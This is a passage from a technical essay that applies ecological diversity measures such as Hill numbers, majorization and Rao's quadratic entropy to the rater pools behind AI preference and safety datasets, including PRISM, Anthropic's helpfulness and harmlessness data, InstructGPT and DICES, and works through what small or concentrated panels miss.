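Participants grouped under one region can also come mostly from one country. The 118 African-born participants come from eight countries, but 91 were born in South Africa, so the effective number of countries at order 2 is only 1.6. Of the 50 participants from the Middle East, 47 are from Israel. The 313 participants from Europe outside the UK are spread much more evenly across 31 countries, with an effective number of 22.7. PRISM's results for African participants are therefore mostly about South Africans, while its results for Europe cover many national groups with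 few people in each.

### A pool of five equal countries

Suppose a developer instead recruited 300 people from each of five countries, the number of countries that Community Alignment, a later preference dataset, recruited from. This pool would score 5 at every order. PRISM's countries of birth are more diverse than that at orders 0, 1 and 2, but less diverse at order infinity. The two profiles cross at about order 12, well beyond the orders most people use.

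PRISM's advantage shrinks when the types are defined differently. By country of residence, the profiles cross at about order 4.6. If the imagined pool's five countries are in five different UN regions, and the developer counts regions instead of countries, the profiles cross at about order 0.74. PRISM then has six regions to the imagined pool's five, but the imagined pool is more diverse at order 1 and above.

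The choice between the pools depends partly on how the developer will use them. PRISM is clearly better for assembling small, mixed panels, because ten people drawn at random from it would represent about 7.0 countries of birth on average, compared with 4.5 for the five-country pool. But the five-country pool has 300 people from each country, enough for reasonably detailed comparisons between countries. In PRISM, 65 of the 74 birth countries have fewer than 20 people, too few to say much about what people from those countries prefer.

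### When every index must agree

Some comparisons do not depend on the order. In work published in 1979 and 1982, the statisticians Ganapati Patil and Charles Taillie described when one community is "intrinsically" more diverse than another. As Kempton explains in *Species diversity* (2002), this holds when repeating two operations turns the less diverse community into the more diverse one. One operation introduces a new species that takes part of an existing species' share. The other transfers some abundance from one species to another so that the two become more equal.

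For a rater pool, both operations move people from more common types to rarer ones, but not so many that the rarer type becomes the more common one. If PRISM had ten fewer people born in the US and ten more born in Nigeria, the pool would be intrinsically more diverse. Its order 2 diversity would rise from 9.55 to 9.81, while its richness would stay at 74.

We can check the condition without finding the sequence of moves by ranking each pool's types from most to least common and adding up their shares in that order. If the combined share of the k most common types is at least as large in pool P as in pool Q for every k, and larger for at least one k, then Q is intrinsically more diverse, and P majorizes Q.

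All the common diversity indices respect this ordering, including every Hill number and Hurlbert's expected number of types in a sample. Hariharan, Krishnan and Deshpande (2026) add, in *On Measures of Dissimilarity on the Majorization Simplex*, that when one list of shares majorizes a different one, their Rényi entropies (the logarithms of their Hill numbers) must differ at every finite order above zero. The entropies can be equal at infinite order and at order 0, as richness was in the Nigerian example.

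PRISM's own countries pass the test:

| Most common countries included | Share of pool by birth | Share of pool by residence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 25.8% |
| 2 | 42.1% | 48.4% |
| 9 | 72.1% | 80.6% |
| 37 | 95.8% | 100% |

The residence figure is also higher at every step between these rows, up to the 74th country, where both reach 100%. The pool is therefore more diverse by birth than by residence on any diversity index. The same reasoning explains why merging countries can never raise a Hill number, since a merger is the first operation in reverse, with one type absorbing another's share.

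Evenness indices do not have to follow the diversity ordering. By the entropy-based formula, evenness is 0.70 for countries of birth and 0.72 for countries of residence, so the list of birth countries is less even, although it is more diverse. Adding rare types raises diversity but makes the shares less equal. Mosler (2001) draws the same distinction in *Multidimensional indices and orders of diversity*, where splitting every type into equal halves raises a diversity index but leaves an evenness index unchanged.

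Neither PRISM nor a pool split equally among five countries majorizes the other, so different diversity indices can rank the two pools differently. PRISM's two most common birth countries account for 42.1% of its people, more than the 40% in any two of the five equal countries. But its top three account for 48.2%, less than the 60% in any three of the equal countries.

Crossing profiles always rule out an intrinsic ordering, but profiles that do not cross are not enough to establish one. Suppose one pool has shares of 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, and another has 50%, 25% and 25%. The Hill numbers favour the four-country pool at every order:

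| Order | 40/40/10/10 | 50/25/25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 3.30 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 2.94 | 2.67 |
| ∞ | 2.5 | 2 |

But the two largest countries hold 80% of the four-country pool and only 75% of the second pool. Mosler notes that the share held by the largest few types can serve as an index, with a smaller share meaning more diversity. A developer worried about two countries dominating the data would therefore reverse the ranking and call the second pool more diverse. To claim that a pool is more diverse by every reasonable index, one has to compare the cumulative shares as well as the profiles.

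Removing everyone born in the US and the UK makes PRISM far more diverse at orders 1, 2 and infinity, but the remaining pool still fails the strict test for being intrinsically more diverse, because it has two fewer countries. The cumulative shares cross only among the last few countries, which have a single participant each, so a developer could reasonably ignore a failure like this.

### Who picks the best model?

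A diverse pool matters more if different people prefer different models. Kirk and colleagues tested whether they do, using 6,669 opening prompts from 1,246 participants who each held equal numbers of the three kinds of conversation. They ranked the models by imagining a walker who moves from model to model and is more likely to move to models that win more of their comparisons. The larger the share of time the walker spends at a model, the higher that model scores.

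The rankings varied by participants' region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked second overall but sixth among participants in the US. Meta's Llama 2 7B fell from seventh overall to fourteenth in Asia, while Mistral 7B rose from fourteenth overall to seventh in Africa. The rankings also varied by topic. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial subjects but not in unguided conversations, and Claude 2 showed the reverse. Newer models have long since replaced all of these, so the changes in rank are more informative than the rankings themselves.

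Some of the regional changes in rank may be noise. PRISM has only 60 Asian-born participants, and in a random sample of 50 people each pair of models was compared only about seven times. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random from the whole pool, the scores of the top ten models varied so much that none stood out clearly. A fall of seven places among at most 60 people is therefore weak evidence that Asian participants as a group have different preferences. The African result comes from more people, but most of them are South African.

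In a second experiment, the researchers tested how well a model chosen by one group would suit another. They drew panels of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the US census-matched sample. They also drew panels of 100 containing only men, only White people, or only people aged 45 and over. Each panel selected the existing model with the highest average rating among its members. The researchers then measured how the whole US sample, and people outside the panel's group, had rated that model. They did not train new models on each group's preferences, which would have been a more direct but much more expensive test.

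Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that people liked less. Panels of 100 men also did worse for the US sample as a whole than mixed panels of 100. For any given average rating, the mixed panels were at least as likely to choose a model that reached it.

All-White panels seemed to do at least as well as mixed panels for the US sample as a whole, but they left people who were not White worse off. A developer who looked only at the sample average would have missed this. White people are overrepresented in the sample relative to the census, even after rebalancing, so the average gives their preferences extra weight.

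No choice of panel could have satisfied everyone. PRISM also measured how often participants rated a model highest when it appeared among the opening responses. The best model in the US was rated highest 45% of the time. With four responses on screen, chance alone would give about 25%, so the model was popular, but people still preferred another response more than half the time.

Repeating the analysis in the UK gave similar results. Kirk and colleagues caution that the samples are small and that groups might differ in ways the survey didn't record. They also couldn't tell whether groups wanted different answers to the same questions or asked different questions that suited different models.

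### What a list of countries leaves out

Every US panel in that experiment had an effective number of countries of one, so a diversity index over countries could not have distinguished the mixed panels from the all-male or all-White ones. The choice between these panels still affected who was satisfied.

The same limitation applies to the pool as a whole. Prolific's screening admitted only fluent English speakers, and about 99% of the text in PRISM is in English. About 65% of participants are White, and 59% have a university degree. All of them had joined an online platform that pays for research tasks and chosen to take part. Recruiting more evenly across countries would not correct any of this if the new participants were also fluent English speakers with degrees and Prolific accounts.

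Measured by the order 2 Hill number, the pool has 9.55 effective countries of birth but only 2.5 effective religious groups and 2.0 effective ethnic groups, leaving out people who preferred not to say. Half the participants are non-religious and a third are Christian. There are 31 Muslims, 12 Buddhists and five Hindus.

These figures also depend on how participants are classified. Participants described their ethnicity and religion in their own words, giving 264 different descriptions of ethnicity and 137 of religion. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo sort these into broad groups, then checked its work by hand, partly because it had labelled people as White when they had written only "american". The final list has eight ethnic groups, including "Other". Treating every description as its own type would have raised ethnic richness from 8 to 264 for the same participants.

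*Biased Heritage* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues, 2025) used an effective number to look for such imbalances in datasets of faces that developers use to train emotion-recognition systems. It subtracted the "effective number of species", which is the Hill number of order 1, from the number of demographic groups to measure how far a dataset fell short of equal representation. PRISM's eight ethnic groups have an effective number of 3.1, so it would fall short by 4.9. The calculation assumes that equal groups are the ideal, which is a choice that doesn't follow from the formula.

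A dataset of faces can have equal numbers of men and women but show most of the women smiling and most of the men angry. An effective number for the whole dataset doesn't reflect such links between a group and an emotion. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues created versions of a large dataset with different kinds of imbalance and trained a model on each. These links carried over into the models' predictions more strongly than a general shortage of one group did, although the researchers warn that their tests may have missed some effects of general shortages.

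A preference dataset can have a similar problem if different people rate different subjects. PRISM's participants chose their own topics, and those in the US asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. A developer who trained a model on PRISM would therefore give Americans more influence over answers about abortion than their share of the pool suggests. To detect this, the developer would have to calculate diversity separately for each topic.

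Kirk and colleagues did something similar with Shannon entropy. They grouped prompts with nearly identical meanings and measured how mixed each group's participants were across combinations of demographic characteristics. In 84% of the groups, the entropy was at least as high as random sampling would produce. In one group, seven religious and seven non-religious participants had asked whether God exists. The researchers used these groups to compare preferences on the same subject, and found that people still differed over which answers they preferred.

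## Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data: when a few raters do most of the work

PRISM asked each participant for six conversations, so no one person could supply much of the data. In 2022, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described a preference dataset in which the work was much less evenly spread. About 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data when the researchers decided which raters to keep. If raters are treated as the types and comparisons as the individuals, the Hill number of order 2 has an exact statistical meaning that the other orders lack.

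### Two early rater pools

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had people chat with a language model that offered two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, people chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful one. The project collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. Only the person having the conversation judged each pair, so the data can't show how many others would have disagreed.

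Most of the data came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Bai and colleagues examined the 20 or so most prolific and kept those who wrote the most sophisticated and varied conversations. They ended up with about 30 "select" workers, who regularly received high-priority tasks. The other workers did tasks less often, mainly on harmlessness.

The select workers also contributed unequally. About half came from Mechanical Turk, which paid by the task, and half from the freelance marketplace Upwork, which paid by the hour. The Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a week. Even if everyone within each half did the same amount of work, the 30 workers would have an effective number of only 20 to 22 at order 2.

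The size of the whole pool is uncertain. A demographic survey was answered by 115 general workers and 28 select workers, but some people may not have replied. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) puts the pool at approximately 115 raters, which counts only the general workers who answered. Anthropic did not release a record of who made each comparison, so outsiders cannot calculate the pool's exact Hill numbers.

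The 80% figure still sets an upper limit on the order 2 diversity. The sum of squared shares is smallest when the 20 busiest people each supply 4% of the data. They then contribute 20 × 0.04², or 0.032, so the order 2 diversity cannot exceed 1/0.032, or about 31, however many other people took part. This limit is approximate, and it may describe only an early stage of the project, before the researchers had chosen their select workers.

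OpenAI used a smaller pool for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. They kept the team small to communicate closely with it. If the contractors shared the work equally, their effective number was 40 at every order, above the limit of 31 for Anthropic's larger pool. If a fifth of them did four-fifths of the work, it was about 12 at order 2.

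The shares also depend on what counts as one judgement. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time. Ranking four responses yields six pairs, while ranking nine yields 36, so a contractor who ranked more responses at a time would have a larger share of the pairs than of the rankings. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward model overfitted when they mixed all the pairs as separate data points, so they kept each ranking's pairs together and gave every ranking equal weight.

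### Why order 2 fits this table

Suppose raters differ in how strongly they favour long answers, and let xᵢ be the strength of rater i's preference. If rater i made a share pᵢ of the comparisons, the average preference in the pooled data is Σ pᵢxᵢ, so raters who made more comparisons have more influence on it. The variance of this average across possible sets of raters measures how much the result depends on who happened to take part.

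If the raters are independent draws from a wider population in which the preference has variance s², multiplying xᵢ by pᵢ multiplies its variance by pᵢ². The variances of independent quantities add up, so

Var(Σ pᵢxᵢ) = s² × Σ pᵢ² = s² / D₂

With N equally busy raters, D₂ is N and the formula becomes the usual s²/N. So in an uneven pool, D₂ is the number of equally busy raters whose average would be just as reliable.

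Each judgement also contains some random error from haste or indecision. If these errors are independent and have variance t², they add t²/n to the variance of the average, where n is the total number of judgements. Collecting another 100,000 comparisons from the same people in the same proportions would shrink this term but leave the first unchanged.

Suppose 20 of 100 raters supply 80% of the labels and the other 80 supply the rest, with the work split equally within each group. Each of the 20 busy raters then has a share of 4%, and each of the others has 0.25%. The squared shares sum to 0.032 + 0.0005 = 0.0325, so D₂, the inverse of that sum, is 30.8. The table compares this pool with two modified versions of it.

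| Pool | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 raters supply 80% | 100 | 43.5 | 30.8 |
| The same, with 100 more people sharing the other 20% | 200 | 51.2 | 31.0 |
| 20 of 100 raters supply 50% | 100 | 80.0 | 64.0 |

The variance from differences between raters is 3.25 times what it would be if all 100 did equal work. Doubling the number of raters barely raises the effective number, because the newcomers only take over part of the small share of work that the less busy raters had. If the busiest raters did only 50% of the work, the effective number would more than double with no new recruits.

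Survey statisticians use the same quantity. In 1965, Leslie Kish defined an effective sample size for surveys that give some respondents more weight than others. With weights wᵢ, the usual formula is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If each rater's weight is the number of comparisons they made, dividing the weights by their total gives each rater's share, pᵢ, and the formula becomes 1/Σ pᵢ². *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) equates a family of such formulas with the Hill numbers.

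*MDRefine* (2024), which describes software for refining molecular simulations, suggests the exponential of entropy (order 1) as an alternative that may be less sensitive to extreme weights. This measure can be useful for other purposes, but it doesn't give the variance of an average. In the example, using 43.5 instead of 30.8 would understate the variance by 29%.

Kish's formula also assumes that the weights are unrelated to the answers. *balance* (2023), a paper on software for correcting biased survey samples, calls such weights "haphazard". For a rater pool, this means assuming that busy raters' preferences don't differ systematically from everyone else's.

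### When busy raters differ from the rest

Suppose the 20 busy raters prefer the shorter answer 70% of the time and the other 80 prefer it 40% of the time. The pooled data would favour shorter answers by 64% to 36%. Giving each rater equal weight would reverse the result, to 46% for the shorter answer. A larger effective number of raters would make the pooled average less variable but would not remove this bias.

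Concentration also makes the weight given to rare views depend on chance. If 5% of people hold a view, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 randomly chosen people hold it, compared with 0.6% for 100 people. Four less busy raters who share a rare view together supply only 1% of the labels, while a single busy rater who holds one supplies 4%.

In Anthropic's survey, 18 of the 115 general workers were 55 or older and 14 were bisexual, but none of the 28 select workers belonged to either group. The select workers were more ethnically diverse at order 2, with about 2.0 effective groups to the general workers' 1.5, although they came from fewer ethnic groups in all. We cannot tell from the survey whether any of these differences affected which responses people preferred.

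Ouyang and colleagues suggest that developers might give more weight to the preferences of a minority group when a model's text particularly affects that group. Doing so can lower the effective number of raters. If five of 100 equally busy raters belong to a group that makes up 20% of the people affected, raising the group's combined weight to 20% cuts the order 2 effective number from 100 to 68. The weighted average becomes more variable, but it reflects the makeup of the people affected, which may well be worth the added variability.

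A model can also learn the habits of individual contributors. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets in which paid workers wrote questions or sentences. They trained BERT, an early language model, to identify the five most productive writers in each dataset from the text alone. The F1 scores, where 1 means perfect identification, were 0.76 to 0.91 on CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, but below 0.5 on MNLI, a much larger dataset with less concentrated authorship.

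Geva and colleagues then tested the model on writers whose work it had not seen in training. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower on questions from five small groups of unseen writers than on random test sets of the same size. Results on the other two datasets were mixed. To check whether some writers had written harder questions, the researchers moved 10 to 30% of a productive writer's examples into the training data. Accuracy on that writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so unfamiliarity with the writer was a large part of the problem.

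These workers wrote text, which makes them much easier to identify than raters who only choose between two responses. Anthropic's raters chose between responses but also wrote their side of each conversation, so a reward model could in principle learn to associate a busy rater's writing style or favourite topics with that person's preferences.

Ouyang and colleagues tested this more directly for InstructGPT, although their prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers. They split their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by contractors in the remaining group. This small gap suggests that the models mainly learned preferences the contractors shared. It is weak evidence about other raters, though, because OpenAI had selected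 the contractors partly for how often they agreed with its researchers.

Imai and colleagues trained models on Anthropic's dataset, on PRISM and on Community Alignment, using a method that estimates how much the strength of preferences varies within a dataset. Anthropic's data generally showed the least variation. Imai and colleagues attribute this partly to its smaller rater pool, but its prompts also covered a narrower range of values, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the pool.

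### Raters who consult the same model

Today's rater pools can be far larger. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media that hundreds of contractors rate and critique ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI. According to an internal document cited in another Cox article, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), some OpenAI projects include more than ten thousand contractors.

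Some of these people break the rules by using AI to do the work. Two contractors told Cox that employers had dismissed people for it, and one admitted using AI. Mercor, a company that hires contractors for such projects, said it immediately removes anyone it catches. The reviewers who look for AI use rely on signs such as repetitive wording and suspiciously fast work, and their instructions forbid AI-detection software as unreliable. The reporting doesn't establish how common the practice is.

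Raters who copy the same model's choices are not independent. If 20 of 100 raters do this, and all 100 submit the same number of labels, the 20 act as one rater with a 20% share of the labels. The squared shares then sum to 80 × 0.01² + 0.2², or 0.048, so the effective number of raters at order 2 is 20.8, not the 100 you would calculate from a table of who submitted each label.

Having a large pool does little to preserve diversity when many raters copy their labels from the same model. If a fraction c of the labels comes from one model, the order 2 effective number of raters cannot exceed 1/c², however many people supply the rest. For example, if 10,000 contractors each supplied the same number of labels and 1,000 of them copied the same model, the effective number of raters would be about 99.

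Most people who consult a model probably don't copy every answer. Partial reliance makes their preferences correlated, and if every pair of raters has the same correlation ρ, the effective number becomes

D₂ / (1 + (D₂ − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1 between raters, 100 equally busy raters are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and adding more raters could never raise that number above ten. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment with 410 people, found that raters shown a language model's suggestions on subjective tasks often adopted them, which moved the overall distribution of labels towards the model's. Raters in the experiment were shown the suggestions by design, but contractors who secretly consult a model may be influenced in the same way.

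Raters' judgments can also become correlated without AI. Anthropic discussed difficult cases with its select workers in a shared Slack channel, and OpenAI gave its contractors detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Such guidance is useful if a developer wants everyone to apply the same policy, but even the effective numbers calculated from shares of work may then overstate how many independent opinions the data contain.

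The formula for correlated raters describes only how much the average varies. If the shared model has a consistent bias, such as toward long answers, the average will also shift in that direction. Developers may accept this influence deliberately. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how Anthropic used feedback from an AI model to train for harmlessness and kept human feedback for helpfulness. The developer then knows which labels came from a model, but when contractors use one without disclosing it, its labels are mixed with human judgements.

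Careless raters cause a different problem. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. A count of effective raters includes people who choose at random, because their choices are independent, even though their labels contain no information about preferences. If 90 of 100 raters prefer response A and the other ten choose at random, response B will receive about five votes, which an analyst could mistake for a rare view.

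## DICES: what 123 raters per conversation show

When only a few people judge each item, an analyst cannot tell a rare view from a careless vote. Most datasets have three to five raters per item, and Anthropic's had one. DICES, a dataset that Google Research released in 2023 with two British universities, includes 350 conversations that the same 123 people judged for safety. With that many raters, an analyst can see how people split on a single item and work out what a smaller panel would have missed.

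### How often the raters disagreed

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, started from 8,000 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They chose 350 for DICES-350, half previously labelled "safe" and half "unsafe". The raters, all in the United States, answered 16 questions about the last reply in each conversation, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. A rater's overall label was "unsafe" if any answer was "yes", "unsure" if there was no "yes" but at least one "unsure", and "safe" otherwise.

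Aroyo and colleagues then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 supplied 36,400 labels, of which just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". The researchers had recruited similar numbers from each of 12 combinations of age and ethnicity, so these percentages do not estimate what Americans in general would say.

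The companion dataset, DICES-990, has 990 conversations and 173 raters in India and the United States, who answered 24 questions. Each conversation has 60 to 70 ratings, but each rater saw only some of the conversations. In DICES-350, every rater rated every conversation, which makes it better for studying disagreement.

The overall percentages don't show how often raters split. A third of the labels would be "unsafe" whether every rater condemned the same third of the conversations or a third of the raters condemned every conversation. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) modelled how the shares of DICES labels vary from one conversation to the next. They fitted a Dirichlet distribution, a standard model for sets of shares that add up to 1, with parameters 5.22, 0.86 and 2.75. These match safe, unsure and unsafe, since dividing each by their total, 8.83, gives average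 shares of 59%, 10% and 31%.

The expected sum of squared shares within a conversation follows from the parameters:

Σ αᵢ(αᵢ + 1) / (8.83 × 9.83) = 0.511

Two raters of the same conversation would therefore give different labels about 49% of the time. Two labels drawn from different conversations would differ 54% of the time, so labels are only slightly less likely to differ when they come from the same conversation.

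According to the same curve, more than half of the raters choose "safe" in about 72% of conversations and "unsafe" in about 12%. No label has a majority in the remaining one in six. At least 80% of raters agree on a label in only about 9% of conversations. These are estimates, and the curve somewhat overstates how often people were unsure. The conversations also come from deliberate attempts to provoke unsafe responses, so raters would presumably agree much more about ordinary requests.

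### Agreement scores are diversity indices

Researchers usually summarise disagreement with an agreement coefficient. A common one for many raters is Fleiss' kappa, from 1971. For a conversation with n raters, of whom nⱼ give label j, it starts from the fraction of pairs of raters who agree:

P = Σ nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Simpson proposed this same formula in 1949, with species in place of labels, to estimate the sum of squared shares from a sample. If 62 of 104 raters say "safe", 35 "unsafe" and seven "unsure", P is 0.468. One minus P, here 0.532, is the Gini–Simpson index without replacement, and 1/P, here 2.14, is the effective number of labels at order 2.

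Kappa then compares the average of P over all conversations with the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, which is the sum of squared shares after pooling every label in the dataset:

κ = (average P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Rearranging gives

κ = 1 − (average disagreement within conversations) / (disagreement in the pooled labels)

Both quantities in the fraction are Gini–Simpson indices. With the values from the fitted curve, kappa is 1 − 0.489/0.544, or about 0.10, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

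The fraction is the kind of ratio that Jost criticised in ecology. If raters' complaints about two conversations were as varied and as separate as the species in Jost's two bird communities, kappa would be only about 0.01. A value that low would correctly show that two raters of the same conversation rarely make the same complaint, but it would not mean that the two conversations drew similar complaints. The distortion is much smaller with two or three labels.

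Kappa is calculated from squared shares, so rare views have little effect on it. In the table, disagreement is the chance that two raters drawn at random from a large pool give different answers.

| How raters split on an item | Disagreement | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 5% | 9.5% | 2 | 1.22 | 1.10 |
| 95%, and five views with 1% each | 9.7% | 6 | 1.32 | 1.11 |
| 70% and 30% | 42% | 2 | 1.84 | 1.72 |

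If 5% of raters choose a different label from the rest, the effective number of labels is 2 at order 0 but only 1.10 at order 2. If that 5% is split among five labels instead of one, richness triples, but disagreement rises by only 0.2 percentage points.

Averaging over conversations hides how disagreement is distributed among them. Disagreement also averages 9.5% if raters are unanimous on 81 conversations out of 100 and evenly split on the other 19. A developer would want to respond differently to a few bitterly contested subjects than to a small minority that objects to everything. Kappa separates these two cases, but it doesn't distinguish a consistent minority from random objections. If 5% of raters object to every conversation and everyone else accepts them all, agreement within conversations equals agreement in the pooled labels, so kappa is zero. It would also be zero if everyone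 objected at random to one conversation in 20.

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) tested *GRASP*, their framework for comparing groups of raters, on DICES-350. They supplement a single coefficient with the share of raters who choose the most popular label and the gap between the entropy of the labels and its maximum. They do not use Hill numbers, but the share depends only on the diversity of order infinity, and the gap on the diversity of order 1. Which ethnic group of raters appeared most united depended on the coefficient. Unlike a plain count of labels, all three measures discount rare labels at least in proportion to how rare they are.

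Using several measures adds little if they rank items in the same order. To check their results about contested items, Jiang and colleagues selected the items with the most disagreement by several methods, including "Gini impurity" and "pairwise disagreement". Gini impurity is computer scientists' name for the Gini–Simpson index, and pairwise disagreement is the same index calculated without replacement. With 25 ratings on every item, pairwise disagreement is always 25/24 of Gini impurity, so the two methods should select the same items, apart from ties. Their selections by entropy were a more independent check.

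### When some labels are closer than others

Fleiss' kappa counts "safe" against "unsure" as a full disagreement, the same as "safe" against "unsafe". The statistician C. R. Rao proposed a more flexible index in 1982, now called Rao's quadratic entropy:

Q = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between types i and j, and the distance from a type to itself is zero. Q is the average distance between two individuals drawn at random with replacement. If every pair of different types is a distance of 1 apart, Q equals the Gini–Simpson index.

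Suppose "unsure" lies halfway between the other two labels, at a distance of 0.5 from each. A conversation that 60% of raters call safe and 40% call unsafe has a Q of 0.48. If the 40% choose "unsure" instead, Q falls to 0.24, but the Gini–Simpson index stays at 0.48.

Krippendorff's alpha, another popular agreement coefficient, contains the same quantity. As Prabhakaran and colleagues explain, alpha equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement between pairs of distinct raters and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For one item, n raters form n(n − 1) ordered pairs, and nᵢnⱼ of them combine label i with a different label j. The average distance between the pairs is therefore

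Dₒ = Σ dᵢⱼ nᵢ nⱼ / (n(n − 1)) = Q × n/(n − 1)

The observed disagreement is Rao's quadratic entropy with a correction for small panels. When all items have the same number of raters, alpha averages this corrected entropy over the items. When the distance between any two different ratings is 1, alpha becomes Fleiss' kappa, apart from a small adjustment to the chance term.

For labels on a numerical scale, researchers often use the squared difference as the distance. An earlier example from HelpSteer3-Preference had five labels, −3, −2, +2, +2 and +3, and the dataset's cleaning rule kept only the last three. With squared differences, the cleaning cuts the observed disagreement from 14.6 to 0.67. If any two different labels count equally as a disagreement, it falls only from 0.90 to 0.67, because that measure doesn't reflect that the removed labels were on the opposite side of the scale from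 the rest.

Even with distances between labels, every index above would show perfect agreement if all 104 raters were unsure about a conversation. Klugmann and Kondermann (2025), in *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations*, build their measure on the same probability that two raters differ, but they treat a "can't solve" answer as ambiguity in itself. If every rater gave that answer, the conversation would score 1, the maximum, instead of 0.

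Adding distances does not change the order of the index either. Rao's formula multiplies one share by another, so a 5% minority at distance 1 from everyone else still contributes 0.095.

### How small panels miss rare views

If a share p of the population holds a view, the probability that a panel of n randomly chosen raters includes nobody who holds it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a view held by 5% of people and a panel of five, that probability is 0.95⁵, or 77%.

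| Share holding the view | Absent from 5 raters | Absent from 10 | Absent from 104 | Raters needed for a 95% chance of including one holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 11% | under 0.1% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | under 0.1% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 0.5% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 35% | 299 |

A single vote could be a mistake, so a pool may need at least two raters who hold a given view. If 5% of people hold the view, 93 raters give a 95% chance of including at least two of them, so DICES-350 is just large enough.

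Unanimity in a small panel is also weak evidence. Five raters would all say "safe" 5% of the time even if 45% of the population disagreed. With 104 raters, unanimity has the same 5% chance when only 2.8% disagree. Small panels can also reverse a majority. If a third of people consider a reply unsafe and the rest safe, a majority of three random raters will call it unsafe 26% of the time, and a majority of five will do so 21% of the time.

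In DICES, that kind of error is probably more common than missing the unsafe label altogether. According to the fitted curve, "unsafe" gets less than a tenth of the votes in only about 6% of conversations. But the three labels are very broad. One rater may answer "unsafe" because of a medical inaccuracy and another because of a racial insult, and either objection could be much rarer than the label. The answers to the 16 separate questions would show some of these differences.

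How a developer assigns raters to conversations also affects which views are missing from the data. If the same five random people judge all 350 conversations, there is a 77% chance that a view held by 5% of people is absent from the entire dataset. If five new people judge each conversation, the view will be absent from about 77% of the conversations, but at least one person who holds it will judge each of the other 79 or so. Only the second design reliably includes the view somewhere in the data, though taking a majority vote on each conversation would then remove it almost every time.

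### Splitting a budget between items and raters

On a fixed budget, having more raters per item means having fewer items. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) compares the choice to reviewing a restaurant by asking 1,000 people to try one meal each or asking 20 people to try the same 50 meals. Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology have studied this trade-off in a series of papers, three of them published in 2026.

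The researchers simulate a comparison between two models whose ranking they already know. The simulator first generates labels from a pool of human raters. Model A draws its answers from the same distribution as the humans, which makes it as good as a model can be, and Model B does the same with added errors. The simulator then scores both models against the human labels under a given design, which sets the number of items and the number of raters per item. After many repetitions, the researchers calculate a p-value, which is the chance of a gap at least this large between the scores if the models were equally good. A design succeeds if the p-value is below 0.05.

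In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) used numerical ratings and fitted their simulator to real datasets, including 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. Even five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common metrics. With 1,000 items, it took at least 25 raters per item to detect the better model by mean absolute error, the average gap between a model's rating and the humans' average. For a fixed budget, as many as 100 raters per item could be worthwhile.

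Pandita and colleagues extended the method to categories, such as safe and unsafe, and tested budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings. For DICES, at one of their larger error settings, the smallest successful budgets were:

| Metric | Total ratings | Raters per conversation | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the most popular label | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Total variation, the gap between the model's and humans' mixes of labels | 500 | 80 | about 6 |
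| Wins, the share of conversations where one model is closer to the humans | 1,000 | 20 | 50 |
| KL divergence, which heavily penalises missing a label that humans gave | 1,000 | 300 | about 3 |

A developer who only wants to match the most popular label should therefore spread the budget over many items, while one who wants a model to reproduce the range of human opinion needs many raters per item. Korn and Welty conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, that reliable results often need more than ten, and that about 1,000 total ratings can be enough if a developer divides them well.

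The figures for raters per conversation are the numbers that gave the lowest p-value at the smallest successful budget, not minimum requirements. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead, the best number of raters for total variation on DICES fell from 80 to seven. Six conversations are also too few to test a chatbot's safety, however many people judge each one. The simulator draws all its conversations from the same distribution, but a real test has to cover medical advice, racial insults and many other subjects on which a model could fail separately.

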